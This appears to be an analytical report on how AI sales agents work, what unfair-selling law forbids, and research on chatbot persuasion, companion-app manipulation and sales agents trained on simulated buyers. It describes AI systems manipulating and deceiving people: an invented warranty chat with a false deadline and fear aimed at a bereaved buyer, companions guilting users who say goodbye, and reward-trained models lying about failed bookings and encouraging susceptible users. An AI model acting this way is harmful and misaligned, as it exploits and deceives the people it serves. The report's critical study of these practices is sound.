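# Consumer protection law and AI sales agents that pressure vulnerable buyers

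## How AI sales agents work and what unfair selling law forbids

An AI sales agent is software, built on a language model, that talks with consumers by text or voice on a seller's behalf and tries to get them to buy. The business that uses the agent on its customers is the deployer, and the company that supplies the agent or its underlying model is the vendor. Consumer protection law limits what a business may do to get a private buyer to agree. It is much older than this software, and legislators wrote most of it with shops, doorsteps, call centres and later websites in mind.

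Such agents are already common. OpenAI (2026) reported in October that Retell AI, whose platform runs voice agents for more than 4,000 businesses, was handling over 100 million calls a month, up from 30 million early in the year. Many of those are support calls or appointment reminders, and OpenAI gives no separate figure for sales. But when OpenAI (2026) introduced Presence, its own product for corporate voice and chat agents, it listed outbound sales among the uses. OpenAI's *How avatarin built a 24/7 retail agent with GPT‑Realtime* (2026) reports that about 30,000 people in Japan tried a shopping agent on the appliance retailer Yamada Denki's online store in two weeks.

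### The parts of an AI sales agent

An AI sales agent consists of a language model, the seller's instructions, data about the customer, a sales target, and tools for tasks such as applying discounts and taking payment. *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (Kaewtawee, Modecrua and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually frank account of how a team built one, a Thai-speaking telephone agent that sold internet packages.

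The language model generates the replies. Kaewtawee and colleagues used a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 that takes in the caller's voice and returns speech directly. This general-purpose model became a seller mostly through its instructions, a document it receives at the start of every conversation. To write them, the team sampled about 1,000 recorded calls, sorted them by how good the human agent was, and studied around 40 of the best to draft a job description. They went through roughly 40 more for each sub-topic, looking for common objections, persuasive techniques and ways to close. The instructions give the agent a name, a warm manner, a sequence of stages from greeting to close, and answers to the usual objections. The agent responds to complaints about the price by describing long-term value and promotions, and it tells hesitant callers that they can cancel within a trial period.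 Under the same instructions, it must not invent offers, and it should offer to take people off the call list if they ask.

A line or two of instructions can change how hard an AI sales agent pressures buyers. The simulated sellers in *What Makes a Sale?* (2026) have an assertiveness setting that determines whether the model is instructed to "push hard on urgency and closing" or to let buyers decide at their own pace.

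AI sales agents get customer data from the seller's files and from the conversation itself. The Thai agent's instructions had slots for the customer's current plan and how long they had held it. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative design in chatbots, lists "behavioral profiling via dialogue" as one such design, in which the model works out a person's beliefs or preferences as they talk. Sellers regard this profiling as a benefit. In OpenAI's account of the Yamada Denki trial, the most important discovery was that every conversation revealed what shoppers cared about and why they hesitated.

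The sales target is where the Thai project is most instructive. In blind scoring by seven evaluators, the first version matched human agents at introductions and product explanations but did worse at handling objections and driving towards a sale. The team found that the instructions had never stated a clear criterion of success, and that all the emphasis on politeness led the model to yield the floor too often. So they made booking an installation the explicit goal and softened the politeness instruction. They also trained the model further on 50 product questions and a dozen well-handled objections. Scores for objection handling and sales drive went up by roughly 20%. Nobody had told the agent to pressure anyone, but most of the changes pushed the same way. (That was a 2025 model. Retell now runs GPT-6 Astra.)

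The vendor's contract can also create a sales target. Sierra, a large supplier of customer-facing agents, charges many of its clients by result. Its *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* lists saved cancellations, upsells and cross-sells among the billable outcomes, and its *Outcomemaxxing* (2026) describes the resulting incentive as getting the job done, for instance to "retain the subscriber" or "increase the basket size". Sierra calls this an alignment of incentives, which is accurate for the vendor and the deployer. But the customer is not a party to the arrangement, and neither company earns anything when a customer who would be better off without the product declines or cancels it.

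AI sales agents use tools to take actions. On Retell's platform, the model requests an action, and the platform carries it out through the business's systems and can write the outcome to the customer's record. Gorgias, which sells a shopping assistant to online stores, advertises that its AI predicts purchase intent and adjusts discounts. *SmartSalesBench* (Teja, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), a test of sales agents on simulated smartphone buyers, gave each artificial seller a maximum discount of between 1,000 and 5,000 rupees. The largest allowance went to a store manager whose listed tactic is "Authority + Urgency". That pairing makes commercial sense because a seller who can grant or withhold a discount at will can also tell the buyer that it is about to expire.

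Each time the buyer writes a message, the platform sends the model the instructions, whatever information it holds on the customer, and the conversation so far. The model then produces a reply or a request to use a tool. Because the model receives the whole conversation each time, a remark the buyer made in passing near the start can still shape the reply when she says no at the end.

### What changes from a web page or a human seller

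A fixed web page shows every visitor the same design, so an investigator can take a screenshot of a fake countdown timer that everybody sees. In a chat, the steering happens through "conversational pacing and follow-up turns," as *The Siren Song of LLMs* puts it, and there may be nothing on the screen to photograph. Someone who worries about the price gets a different reply from someone who mentions a funeral, and neither sees the other's reply. The contrast is partly one of degree, because plenty of online shops already vary their offers by visitor.

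Human salespeople also adapt to the buyer, and good ones do it very well. But they get tired and their time costs money, which limits how long they will pursue a reluctant customer. Vendors now market AI agents as free of this limit. Sierra's *The next Horizon in agents* presents agents that pursue a sale "over days, weeks, or months" and learn from each sale or rejection. Sierra's *The follow-up is the sale* describes insurers following up with every prospective customer "until they buy or move on", and quotes a client who lacked the staff to call them all.

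The agent in Sierra's illustration behaves fairly well, dropping the subject when the customer isn't ready and offering to bring in a licensed human representative. Patience also benefits some buyers. Customers in the Yamada Denki trial found the agent easier to talk to than a sales associate and liked being able to repeat a question without stress. Both accounts are suppliers' promotional material and deserve some skepticism, but patience is a valid advantage, especially for older people. However, shoppers also talked candidly about their budgets and doubts, which a less scrupulous deployer could exploit.

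A manager or a court can ask a human seller why she brought up the customer's dead husband. An AI sales agent often leaves a better record than she would, since many platforms keep the full transcript, but nobody remembers why it said what it did. If someone questions the model the next day, it will make up a plausible explanation on the spot. And if the agent learns from each sale, investigators may test a different version from the one that made the sale. These problems are unlikely to excuse the business. In *Agentic AI as Customer Support 2.0 and Sales Expert*, the law firm Bird & Bird expects the law to treat the system as an extension of the company deploying it and to hold that company fully responsible.

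### Deception, pressure and vulnerability

Three ideas recur in unfair selling law across countries. The first is deception, which is a false or misleading statement, or silence about something important, that is likely to lead a buyer to a decision they would not otherwise have made. In one of Bird & Bird's examples, an agent invents a longer battery life for a product, which counts as deception whether or not anyone intended it.

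A seller can pressure a buyer unfairly without saying anything false. EU and UK law call selling an aggressive practice when it impairs a consumer's free choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence. Undue influence broadly means using a position of power or trust over someone to obtain a decision. Correcting the facts does not help a buyer who is pressured this way, and recognising the tactic may not help much either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which people who spotted a manipulative design still reported that it influenced them.

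Third, the law gives vulnerable buyers special protection, so a sales pitch can be lawful when aimed at most people but unlawful when aimed at them. A vulnerable consumer is less able to resist a sales practice, either for a lasting reason, such as old age or disability, or for a situational one, such as bereavement, sudden debt or the loss of a job. Situational vulnerability can affect someone who was a hard-headed shopper the month before.

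Lasting vulnerability is easier to write into a statute, because a legislator can list the groups. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* extends the last category to some temporary circumstances, such as temporary unemployment and over-indebtedness. It excludes loneliness and "grievances" (which could well be a slip for "grief", though the guidelines don't explain) on the ground that anyone may experience them. The Commission adds that the Act's separate ban on manipulative techniques may still apply. On this reading, the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities protects a bereaved woman of 79 because of her age, not her bereavement.

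That is an awkward place to draw the line for conversational software. A seller may already hold a customer's date of birth, but what makes her vulnerable in a particular month mostly comes out in conversation, which the agent uses to decide what to say.

### Persuasion, pressure and fraud

The law lets sellers persuade buyers, including by appealing to their feelings. The law firm DLA Piper (2025), summarising the European Commission's guidelines, quotes a description of lawful persuasion that covers appeals to "reason and emotions" so long as the AI system's objectives and functioning are explained. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* adds two conditions, free and informed consent and compliance with other applicable law. An agent selling home warranties can therefore give true reasons to buy one, such as that repairs are expensive and that a broken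 furnace in January is miserable.

Outright fraud is at the other extreme. The seller offers a warranty that does not exist, invents a company, or impersonates the buyer's bank over the phone. AI makes these schemes cheaper to run. They are clearly illegal, and the main difficulty is catching the people behind them.

Unlawful pressure falls between the two and is the main subject here. The company is real, the product works and the buyer has seen the price, but the conversation wears her down until she agrees. The categories can overlap. "Only 10 minutes left!", one of the lines that Bird & Bird warns may infringe EU law, is deceptive if more than ten minutes are left, and it hurries the buyer either way. The firm also lists the personalised nudge ("You deserve this") and the agent that keeps prompting a purchase after the customer has hesitated. These may contain no false statement. DLA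 Piper notes that the AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques does not require human intent to deceive, which matters because the software can come up with a tactic that nobody wrote down.

### The warranty conversation

The conversation below is an invented text chat on the website of a company that sells home warranties, which are contracts that pay for repairs to things like heating and plumbing. The warranty costs $89 a month for five years, or $5,340 in total. In this example, the warranty is genuine and the company's price list has no end date. The buyer is 79 and recently widowed. Here, a pressure tactic is a message that uses urgency, guilt, fear, flattery or repetition to get a decision, instead of facts about the product.

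| Turn | What happens | Pressure tactic | What the agent could infer about her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She asks what the warranty costs and whether it covers an old furnace. | | She has a particular repair in mind. |
| 2 | The agent confirms that it does, lists the other repairs and gives the monthly price, the term and the total. | None | |
| 3 | She mentions that she is 79, that her husband died last month and that she is frightened of managing the house alone. | | Her age (lasting); bereavement, fear and living alone (situational). |
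| 4 | The agent offers condolences and tells her how strong and sensible she is to take this on so soon. | Flattery | |
| 5 | She asks again whether the warranty covers the furnace. | | She may be having trouble following, or may just be distracted. |
| 6 | The agent confirms it again and adds that the price ends today. | Urgency, and the claim is false | |
| 7 | She declines. She would like to ask her son at the weekend. | | She has an adviser she trusts, and he is not there. |
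| 8 | The agent recalls her fear of managing alone and asks what she would do if the heat failed tonight. | Fear | |
| 9 | She declines again. It is a lot of money and she is tired. | | Cost worries her, and her resistance may be weakening. |
| 10 | The agent repeats that the price ends today and that she need not face the house alone, and sends a payment link. She pays. | Repetition of urgency and fear | |

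The deadline is the only false claim in the chat, so a rule against deception covers little else. Without the deadline, the buyer would still face turn 8, which contains a question and a fact she supplied herself.

She stated her age and her loss outright. The repeated question at turn 5 is weaker evidence, since people repeat themselves because of failing memory, grief, poor eyesight or an interruption, and the agent can't tell which. A shop assistant who noticed the repetition would probably have slowed down.

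A company can get this result without writing anything sinister. The Thai telesales agent's instructions were to acknowledge a customer's concerns and respond with empathy and concrete value. That is decent advice, but this customer's concern is being alone in the house, and a model that applies the advice to her with a sale as its goal could easily produce turn 8. The language in that turn is gloomy, and *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) warns that pessimistic wording from a chatbot can set off negative emotions that increase compliance.

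By turn 7, the buyer had all the facts about the warranty that she was going to get, had said no, and had named the person she wanted to talk to first. The agent kept messaging her but gave her no more information about the product. This weakens the seller's otherwise reasonable defence that she opened the chat and asked about the furnace, that the risk is real, that she saw the full price before she paid, and that a considerate human seller might also have mentioned what happens when the heat goes off.

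## Experiments on people whom a chatbot tries to sway

The widow in the warranty conversation is fictional, so her payment is not evidence that such tactics work. Two sets of experiments on real people come fairly close to her situation. One tested whether a chatbot can steer shoppers towards a particular product, and the other tested whether emotional messages keep people talking after they say goodbye. No participant faced both tactics at once, and none had more than a few dollars at stake.

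### Steering the choice of an e-book

For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles, priced between $2.99 and $10, and picked one to receive afterwards. The software marked a random fifth of the books on display as sponsored, so a shopper unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

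The first experiment, in January 2026, had three versions of the shop. The first was a search page that put sponsored books at the top of each page of results. The second was a neutral chatbot that showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first, and described them all in the same plain language. The third looked identical to the second, but the researchers instructed the model to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. In February they ran two more versions of the persuading chatbot, one with a warning and "Sponsored" labels and the other with instructions to hide its intent. They spread the chat participants across five models, all near the frontier at the time: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235B.

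| Version of the shop | People | Chose a sponsored book | Kept the book instead of $1 | Reported noticing any bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 402 | 22.4% | 33.1% | 11.7% |
| Neutral chatbot | 403 | 26.8% | 30.3% | 10.7% |
| Persuading chatbot | 404 | 61.2% | 37.6% | 22.3% |
| Persuading chatbot with labels and a warning | 400 | 55.5% | 38.7% | 39.9% |
| Persuading chatbot told to hide its intent | 403 | 40.7% | 38.2% | 14.6% |

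Conversation alone made little difference, and the small gap between the search page and the neutral chatbot could easily be due to chance. Nearly all of the effect came from instructing the chatbot to persuade. With that instruction, the rate ranged from 47.6% for GPT-5.2 to 67.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction, but with about 80 people per model, the experiment could have missed fairly large differences.

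Salvi and colleagues also coded the transcripts for eleven persuasion tactics. The persuading chatbot used superlatives or emotional language about sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than about the others. It linked sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes 65 points more often. Demonstrably false praise was rare, with a gap of only 3 points. The two tactics that best predicted a sponsored choice were adding caveats and warnings to the other book and describing it flatly, with no reason to read it. These are correlations, since the model adapted its tactics to each conversation, and some readers may have both prompted more steering and been easier to persuade.

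An investigator who checked those chats for false statements would find very few. The warranty conversation has no rival product to criticize, but the buyer could wait until the weekend and ask her son, and turn 8 makes waiting look frightening. That resembles the experiment only in part, because the eleven tactics tested don't include urgency, guilt, fear, flattery or repetition. The experiment therefore measured slanted advice and provides little evidence about pressure in the sense used here.

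### A book or a dollar

After choosing, each participant could keep the book or swap it for a $1 bonus, which was meant to test whether people wanted what the chatbot had talked them into. Between 30% and 39% kept the book in all versions, with no significant differences among them, and Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models "generated genuine conviction".

That reading is somewhat generous. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, but most people in every version gave theirs up for a dollar, so they probably didn't want any of the books very much. The keep rate also mixes people who chose sponsored books with people who didn't. The margin of error is wide too. Compared with the search page, the persuading chatbot could have lowered the rate by almost 5 percentage points or raised it by almost 14. The test does make mass regret within minutes of the choice unlikely.

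The researchers then revealed the purpose of the study, named the sponsored books and offered the swap again. The keep rate fell by about 5 points in all three persuading versions, against 1.2 points for the search page. Most people who had kept their book still kept it. (The team later found that it could not deliver the e-books and paid out their price instead, but participants didn't know this when they chose.)

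A regulator would struggle to use the testimony of a buyer who stands by her choice after learning how the seller steered her. She may be right that the book suits her. But a mistake about a $7 book costs her very little, and she would have more reason to reconsider a five-year contract for $5,340.

### Whether buyers notice, and whether labels help

Fewer than a quarter of the people who dealt with the persuading chatbot reported any bias. About 80% of the books those people named as its targets were sponsored, so the problem was mostly that people didn't suspect bias at all. When instructed to hide its intent, the chatbot was about a third less successful, but the share of people who noticed bias fell to 14.6%, statistically indistinguishable from the share for the search page. A deployer worried about complaints might therefore prefer the chatbot that hides its intent.

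Salvi and colleagues had predicted that a warning and labels would weaken the effect. The rate of sponsored choices fell by 5.7 percentage points, but the uncertainty ranges from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4, and the labelled and unlabelled groups took part in different months. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that labels don't work. It does suggest that they leave most of the effect in place, since more than half of the people who saw them still chose a sponsored book.

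Only 39.9% of the labelled group reported bias, even though the researchers had told them about the promotion beforehand. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people read the label as a fact about the book and did not apply it to the chatbot's arguments. Some participants may have thought that openly declared sponsorship isn't bias.

Two later experiments on labels had different results. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment that recruited 2,800 people. Those who reported a personal dispute discussed it with a chatbot instructed to treat their conduct as reasonable. Some saw no banner, some saw a notice that the chatbot was an AI, and others saw a warning about its flattery, with or without a description of the harms. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot, but not its influence on them. Of the label experiments,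 this is the closest to turn 4 of the warranty conversation, where the agent flatters the widow.

By contrast, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced persuasion. Its roughly 1,500 participants discussed public policy with a chatbot. One group saw a label identifying the chatbot as an AI, another saw a disclosure of its intent, and a control group saw neither. Even in the control group, 98% knew afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Buyers in a text chat may therefore already know that the seller is a machine without seeing a notice.

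*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) summarises a 2019 field experiment on loan renewals by Luo and colleagues, in which undisclosed chatbots sold as well as proficient human workers. Telling customers at the start that they were dealing with a bot cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Disclosure probably matters most when it surprises people, which is now more likely on the telephone than in a chat window.

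It is harder to explain why disclosing intent should work for policy and not for books. One plausible reason is that people have views on policy to defend, while sponsorship makes little difference to how good a thriller is. A visitor to a warranty company's website can already guess that its assistant is there to sell her a warranty, so disclosing this may add little. None of these experiments tested a correction placed beside the pressuring claim, such as a note next to "the price ends today" stating that the price list has no end date.

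### Pressure after a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants, and most earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what these apps do when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to software. In three sets of real conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

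They then audited six popular apps, collecting 200 replies to farewells from each. The apps were real but the users were not: GPT-4o wrote four messages of small talk, and the researchers followed them with a stock goodbye. Two of the authors sorted the replies into six kinds of manipulation:

- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon
- hinting at something the user will miss
- implying that the departure hurts the chatbot
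- pressing the user to answer a question
- carrying on as if there had been no goodbye
- describing physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm

At least one of these manipulative tactics appeared in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. The average across those five apps is 37.4%, the paper's headline figure. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies was manipulative. Including it lowers the average to about 31%.

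The audit used fresh accounts or new conversations, so the pressure cannot have depended on a long relationship. The audit doesn't show whether developers asked for the pressure or whether it emerged from training, and De Freitas and colleagues leave that question open.

The researchers tested whether these replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye, which the companion answered with one of six scripted messages. Participants could then end the conversation or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read a two-line version of the exchange and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table combines results from both studies.

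| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed (seconds) | Average further messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| There is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| It exists only for the user and needs them | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

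All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. The abstract's claim that engagement rose by up to 14 times is based on the number of messages, and the multiple is so large because the neutral group sent almost no further messages. Time spent rose from a quarter of a minute to a little over a minute and a half at most. Participants had said goodbye because the software told them to, so some may not have been in a hurry to leave.

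Curiosity explained why people stayed after the message about one more thing, while anger led people to write more in reply to all five messages. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that about three-quarters of those participants repeated that they were leaving. About 43% were polite, and a few reassured the chatbot or offered to come back later.

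This kind of politeness helps a seller. At turn 7 of the warranty conversation, the widow says she wants to ask her son, which is effectively a goodbye, and at turn 8 the agent replies with a question. Many people would feel rude closing the window without answering. In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the message about one more thing worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, which suggests that the agent wouldn't need to build a relationship first.

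The clumsy tactics, pleading and restraint, sharply raised people's intention to quit and to warn others, and made them more willing to hold the company liable. The promise of one more thing kept people in the chat longest and produced no significant increase on any of those measures. Participants did rate it as more manipulative than the neutral reply, so they apparently noticed the tactic but didn't mind it. If buyers react the same way, regulators will receive complaints mainly about badly written agents. But the participants had read two lines about a fictional app, and someone who had just paid for something might feel differently.

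Neither set of experiments appears to have been directly replicated. The nearest follow-up on companions is a qualitative study, *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), based on interviews with 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were between 18 and 25. Most of them shared excerpts from their chats. The companions coaxed users into further conversation and claimed to need their care. One threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. The researchers recruited on social media and approached people who had posted about their experiences, so the study cannot show how common this behavior is. It does confirm that companions pressure real users as well as users simulated by GPT-4o.

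### Sales chatbots on live websites

Unlike the laboratory studies, field experiments measure what customers buy with their own money. Tannenbaum randomised 14.8 million visitors to 100 commercial websites between May and September 2026. Some saw no AI agent, some saw Javo, an agent trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations, and some saw an agent built on GPT-5.2. On 20 of the sites, a further group could chat with the site's own staff.

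The AI sales agent Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent. Among people who used the chat, 11.26% of those served by Javo bought, booked or became a sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those served by human staff. Each conversation with Javo cost 1.8% as much as one with human staff. Javo identified itself as an AI in its greeting, so the drop in sales from disclosure that Luo and colleagues measured in 2019 may now be much smaller.

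Tannenbaum, the founder and chief executive of the company that sells Javo, claims no independent statistical review or study registration. Javo earned 16.9% more per visitor than the GPT-5.2 agent but only 10.0% more than no agent, which would mean that adding a GPT-5.2 agent to a website lowered its revenue by about 6%. That is possible but surprising enough to need an explanation, and the paper gives none.

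The direction of the main result is easier to believe, because it agrees with other work. Tannenbaum cites a 2025 experiment by Fang and colleagues on a large retail platform, where a chatbot that answered questions before purchase raised sales by 16.3% compared with no service, and returns and ratings did not get worse. Sales may have risen simply because shoppers got their questions answered. But in another experiment, described in the online publication ProMarket, people who relied on conversational AI for shopping advice tended to spend more without getting better products.

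Tannenbaum also had auditors check both AI agents for pressure. The agents had instructions and filters against false urgency, false scarcity and similar tricks, and the auditors found prohibited tactics in 0.01% of Javo's turns and 0.05% of the GPT-5.2 agent's. This suggests that a deployer who forbids false deadlines can largely prevent them. But those percentages cover only false scarcity, false urgency and invented social proof, all forms of deception, so turn 6 of the warranty conversation would count as a violation and turn 8 would not. The auditors' rubric has a separate label for pushing again after a clear refusal, but the paper reports no rate for it.

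Returns and complaints were no higher with Javo than without it. These are reasonable checks for problems such as a sofa in the wrong colour, but weaker checks for pressure, because a buyer who thinks she agreed freely or is embarrassed that she gave in may not complain or return the product. At four home-services firms, the sites most like a warranty company, the study counted sales leads, not completed sales.

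### Who took part

None of this research looks separately at buyers whom the law treats as vulnerable. Of the 2,012 participants in the e-book experiments, 129 were 65 or older, about 26 in each version of the shop, and Salvi and colleagues report no results by age. The average age in the companion experiments was between 42 and 46. Javo did not ask for or infer customers' age, health or financial hardship. This is a sensible protection for customers, but it also prevents anyone from checking whether the extra sales came disproportionately from people in difficulty.

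An average can hide large differences between people. A tactic that sways most people slightly and a few enormously may produce the same average as one that sways everybody a little. Older or grieving buyers may not always give way more easily, since some will be warier of a sales chatbot than a 30-year-old who uses one every day.

A direct test would mean pressuring recently bereaved people to sign expensive contracts, which an ethics board would be very unlikely to approve. Researchers can freely run the same test on simulated buyers because no real person would lose money.

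## Sales agents trained and tested on simulated buyers

A simulated buyer is a second language model that plays the customer. Developers give it a character, a budget and some reasons to hesitate, let it talk to a sales agent thousands of times, and score the conversations. They can use the scores to compare agents or train one. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, an algorithm adjusts the agent after each batch of conversations to make high-scoring replies more likely. If the score counts only completed sales, a clear answer about furnace cover and a remark about spending a cold night alone get the same score when both end in a purchase.

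### How a chatbot learned to single people out

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested a similar set-up. The reward was a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from a simulated user, and the chatbots sold nothing. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model that initially behaved well in almost all of their tests.

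In one setting, a user asks the chatbot to book something, such as a flight. The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this. The chatbot's replies vary by chance. Replies that admit the error tend to get a thumbs-down, while vaguer ones get better ratings. Training makes the vaguer replies more common, and the next round of conversations uses the retrained chatbot. Within a few rounds, chatbots trained this way were behaving badly. Without being instructed to, the booking chatbot told users that the booking had succeeded, or asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

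In another setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence. Most valued sound advice, but a small minority rated encouragement highly. Background notes on this minority suggested that they were gullible or relied too heavily on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the trained model encouraged them and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

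The model could earn the highest score only by treating two groups of users differently. Encouraging everyone would have lost it the approval of 98 users in 100, and advising everyone well would have lost it the approval of the other two. The background notes let it tell the groups apart, and the result also held when the notes did not describe the smaller group as gullible. Turn 3 of the warranty conversation provides the same sort of cue.

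The remedies Williams and colleagues tried were disappointing. Mixing in ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the model's results on standard safety tests but barely reduced harmful replies in the therapy setting. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often worked better. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying and learned to steer people away from booking instead. Similarly, a seller who filters out false deadlines could find that turn 6 of the warranty conversation disappears and more messages like turn 8 replace it. The trained model's written reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, so an investigator who read it for signs of ill intent might find none.

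Williams and colleagues assumed the 2% figure and decided which users were susceptible and what those users would reward. The experiment therefore doesn't estimate how many such people exist, but it does show that a model can learn to identify them during training.

### Rewarding the pitch that sells

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to sell to simulated customers. The models wrote competing pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. GPT-4o-mini played 20 different customers, who chose between the pitches, and the researchers trained each model on the winning pitches. In a variant, the models also learned to predict the customers' comments. GPT-4o then checked the pitches for claims that did not match the product description.

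| Model and training | Contests won against the untrained version | Pitches that misrepresented the product, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, winning pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, winning pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

Misrepresentation rose in all four cases, but from a low base. The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. In relative terms, misrepresentation rose most in Qwen, even though its sales barely changed. This doesn't fit well with the idea that false claims drive sales.

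The sales gain carried over to people. El and Zou showed human raters pairs of product descriptions, and the raters preferred the trained Llama model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). But these models wrote a single pitch and never had to answer a buyer who refused, and most of the problems in the warranty conversation start when the agent responds to a refusal.

### False deadlines from sellers that nobody had trained

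Bargaining gives a seller more room to apply pressure. In *EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025), language models haggled with each other over 20 items and rentals taken from Craigslist listings. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 each played both buyer and seller. Some sellers invented deadlines, such as "If you cannot commit within the next 5 rounds, the price will increase." Others made false claims about a product's condition or the demand for it. In one transcript, the model selling a mountain bike cited the memories attached to the bike as a reason not to accept less.

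EvoEmo evolves the buyer's emotions and uses the buyer's savings as its reward, while the sellers stayed fixed. This doesn't fit Long and colleagues' claim that the sellers learned these tactics through EvoEmo's optimisation. The sellers had instructions to get the highest possible price and a notional commission of 10% of the profit. Their instructions also barred them from raising a price above their last offer, so the seller quoted above threatened something it wasn't allowed to do.

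If anything, this makes the result more relevant to ordinary deployers, most of whom will write instructions for an existing model rather than train one. Long and colleagues point out that such models have already learned from many examples of manipulative selling in sales manuals, films and on the internet. A price target in the instructions may be enough to make a model use those tactics. The paper gives examples of the tactics but no count, so it is unclear how often this happens.

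### What the sales benchmarks count

Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, can become targets that developers tune their agents to meet. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how well agents sell, and neither penalises harm to the buyer.

*Sell More, Play Less* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents SalesLLM, which tests sales agents on simulated customers in 1,805 financial services and consumer goods scenarios. Half of the score measures the customer's intention to buy at the end of the conversation. The other half comes from a model that judges how far the agent advanced the deal. That model is instructed to mark down over-promising and repetitive turns, but no part of the score depends on whether the customer needs the product, can afford it or will regret buying it.

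On the intention scale, a clear intention to buy earns 10 points, a refusal earns 6 and a perfunctory brush-off earns 4. An agent facing a refusal therefore gains 4 points if another push succeeds and loses 2 if it irritates the customer into a brush-off. On average, pushing raises this half of the score if it succeeds more than a third of the time.

SalesLLM can penalise pressure that fails. In one example, a customer says they will think about buying a fitness tracker. The agent responds by offering a limited-time discount, saying that other hesitant customers ended up happy, and warning that stock is limited. The customer asks it to stop sending messages, and the score falls from 4.74 to 3.80. The score fell because the agent lost the customer, and it would have risen if the customer had given in.

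Even that penalty depends on which model plays the buyer. The customer in this example was CustomerLM, which Su and colleagues trained on more than 8,000 sales dialogues involving crowdworkers. They found that GPT-4o, playing the same role, stays polite under such pressure. When they scored 15 sales agents against both simulated buyers, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.57 in Chinese and 0.24 in English, so changing the simulated buyer could change which agent a developer picks as the best.

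Su and colleagues also found agents offering discounts that weren't in their instructions. They describe some of the invented details in a high-scoring conversation as "beneficial hallucinations". In the published excerpt, the agent assures a customer that the right shoe size is in stock, though the customer hasn't mentioned a size. That conversation scored 8.5 out of 10, while an agent that kept asking questions in the same scenario scored 4.2.

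SmartSalesBench, the smartphone benchmark from Teja and colleagues, mainly measures how many conversations end in a purchase, how well the simulated buyer keeps up its resistance, and how often the buyer slips into helping the seller. The resistance score measures how realistic the simulation is, not how well customers are protected. Teja and colleagues also calculate a Sales Pressure Index for every session, but they have left the results for a later paper. The simulated buyers include an older man who fears that the phone will be too complicated and a first-time buyer who fears choosing the wrong one, and the index might show whether agents push these two harder than the rest.

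In one experiment on escalation, if a buyer's interest was still low at the fifth turn or later, the store manager took over with his urgency tactics and larger discount. This made little difference to the share of conversations ending in a purchase. Across all models, the share fell by 0.8 percentage points from the baseline of 44.4%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the model Teja and colleagues trusted most, it rose from 24.2% to 25.4%.

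The definition of a purchase also favors the seller. A positive reply within two turns of the agent mentioning a payment link counts, so an "okay" from a weary buyer might qualify. This matters more if the benchmark is used for training. Teja and colleagues have already tried training a small model on the 200 best sessions, though they tested it on too few examples to draw conclusions.

### Simulated buyers who rarely walk away

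The value of training a sales agent on simulated buyers depends on how closely they resemble real ones. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) could check this resemblance against 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service to find partners for their adult children. Of those conversations, 793 ended in a verified payment.

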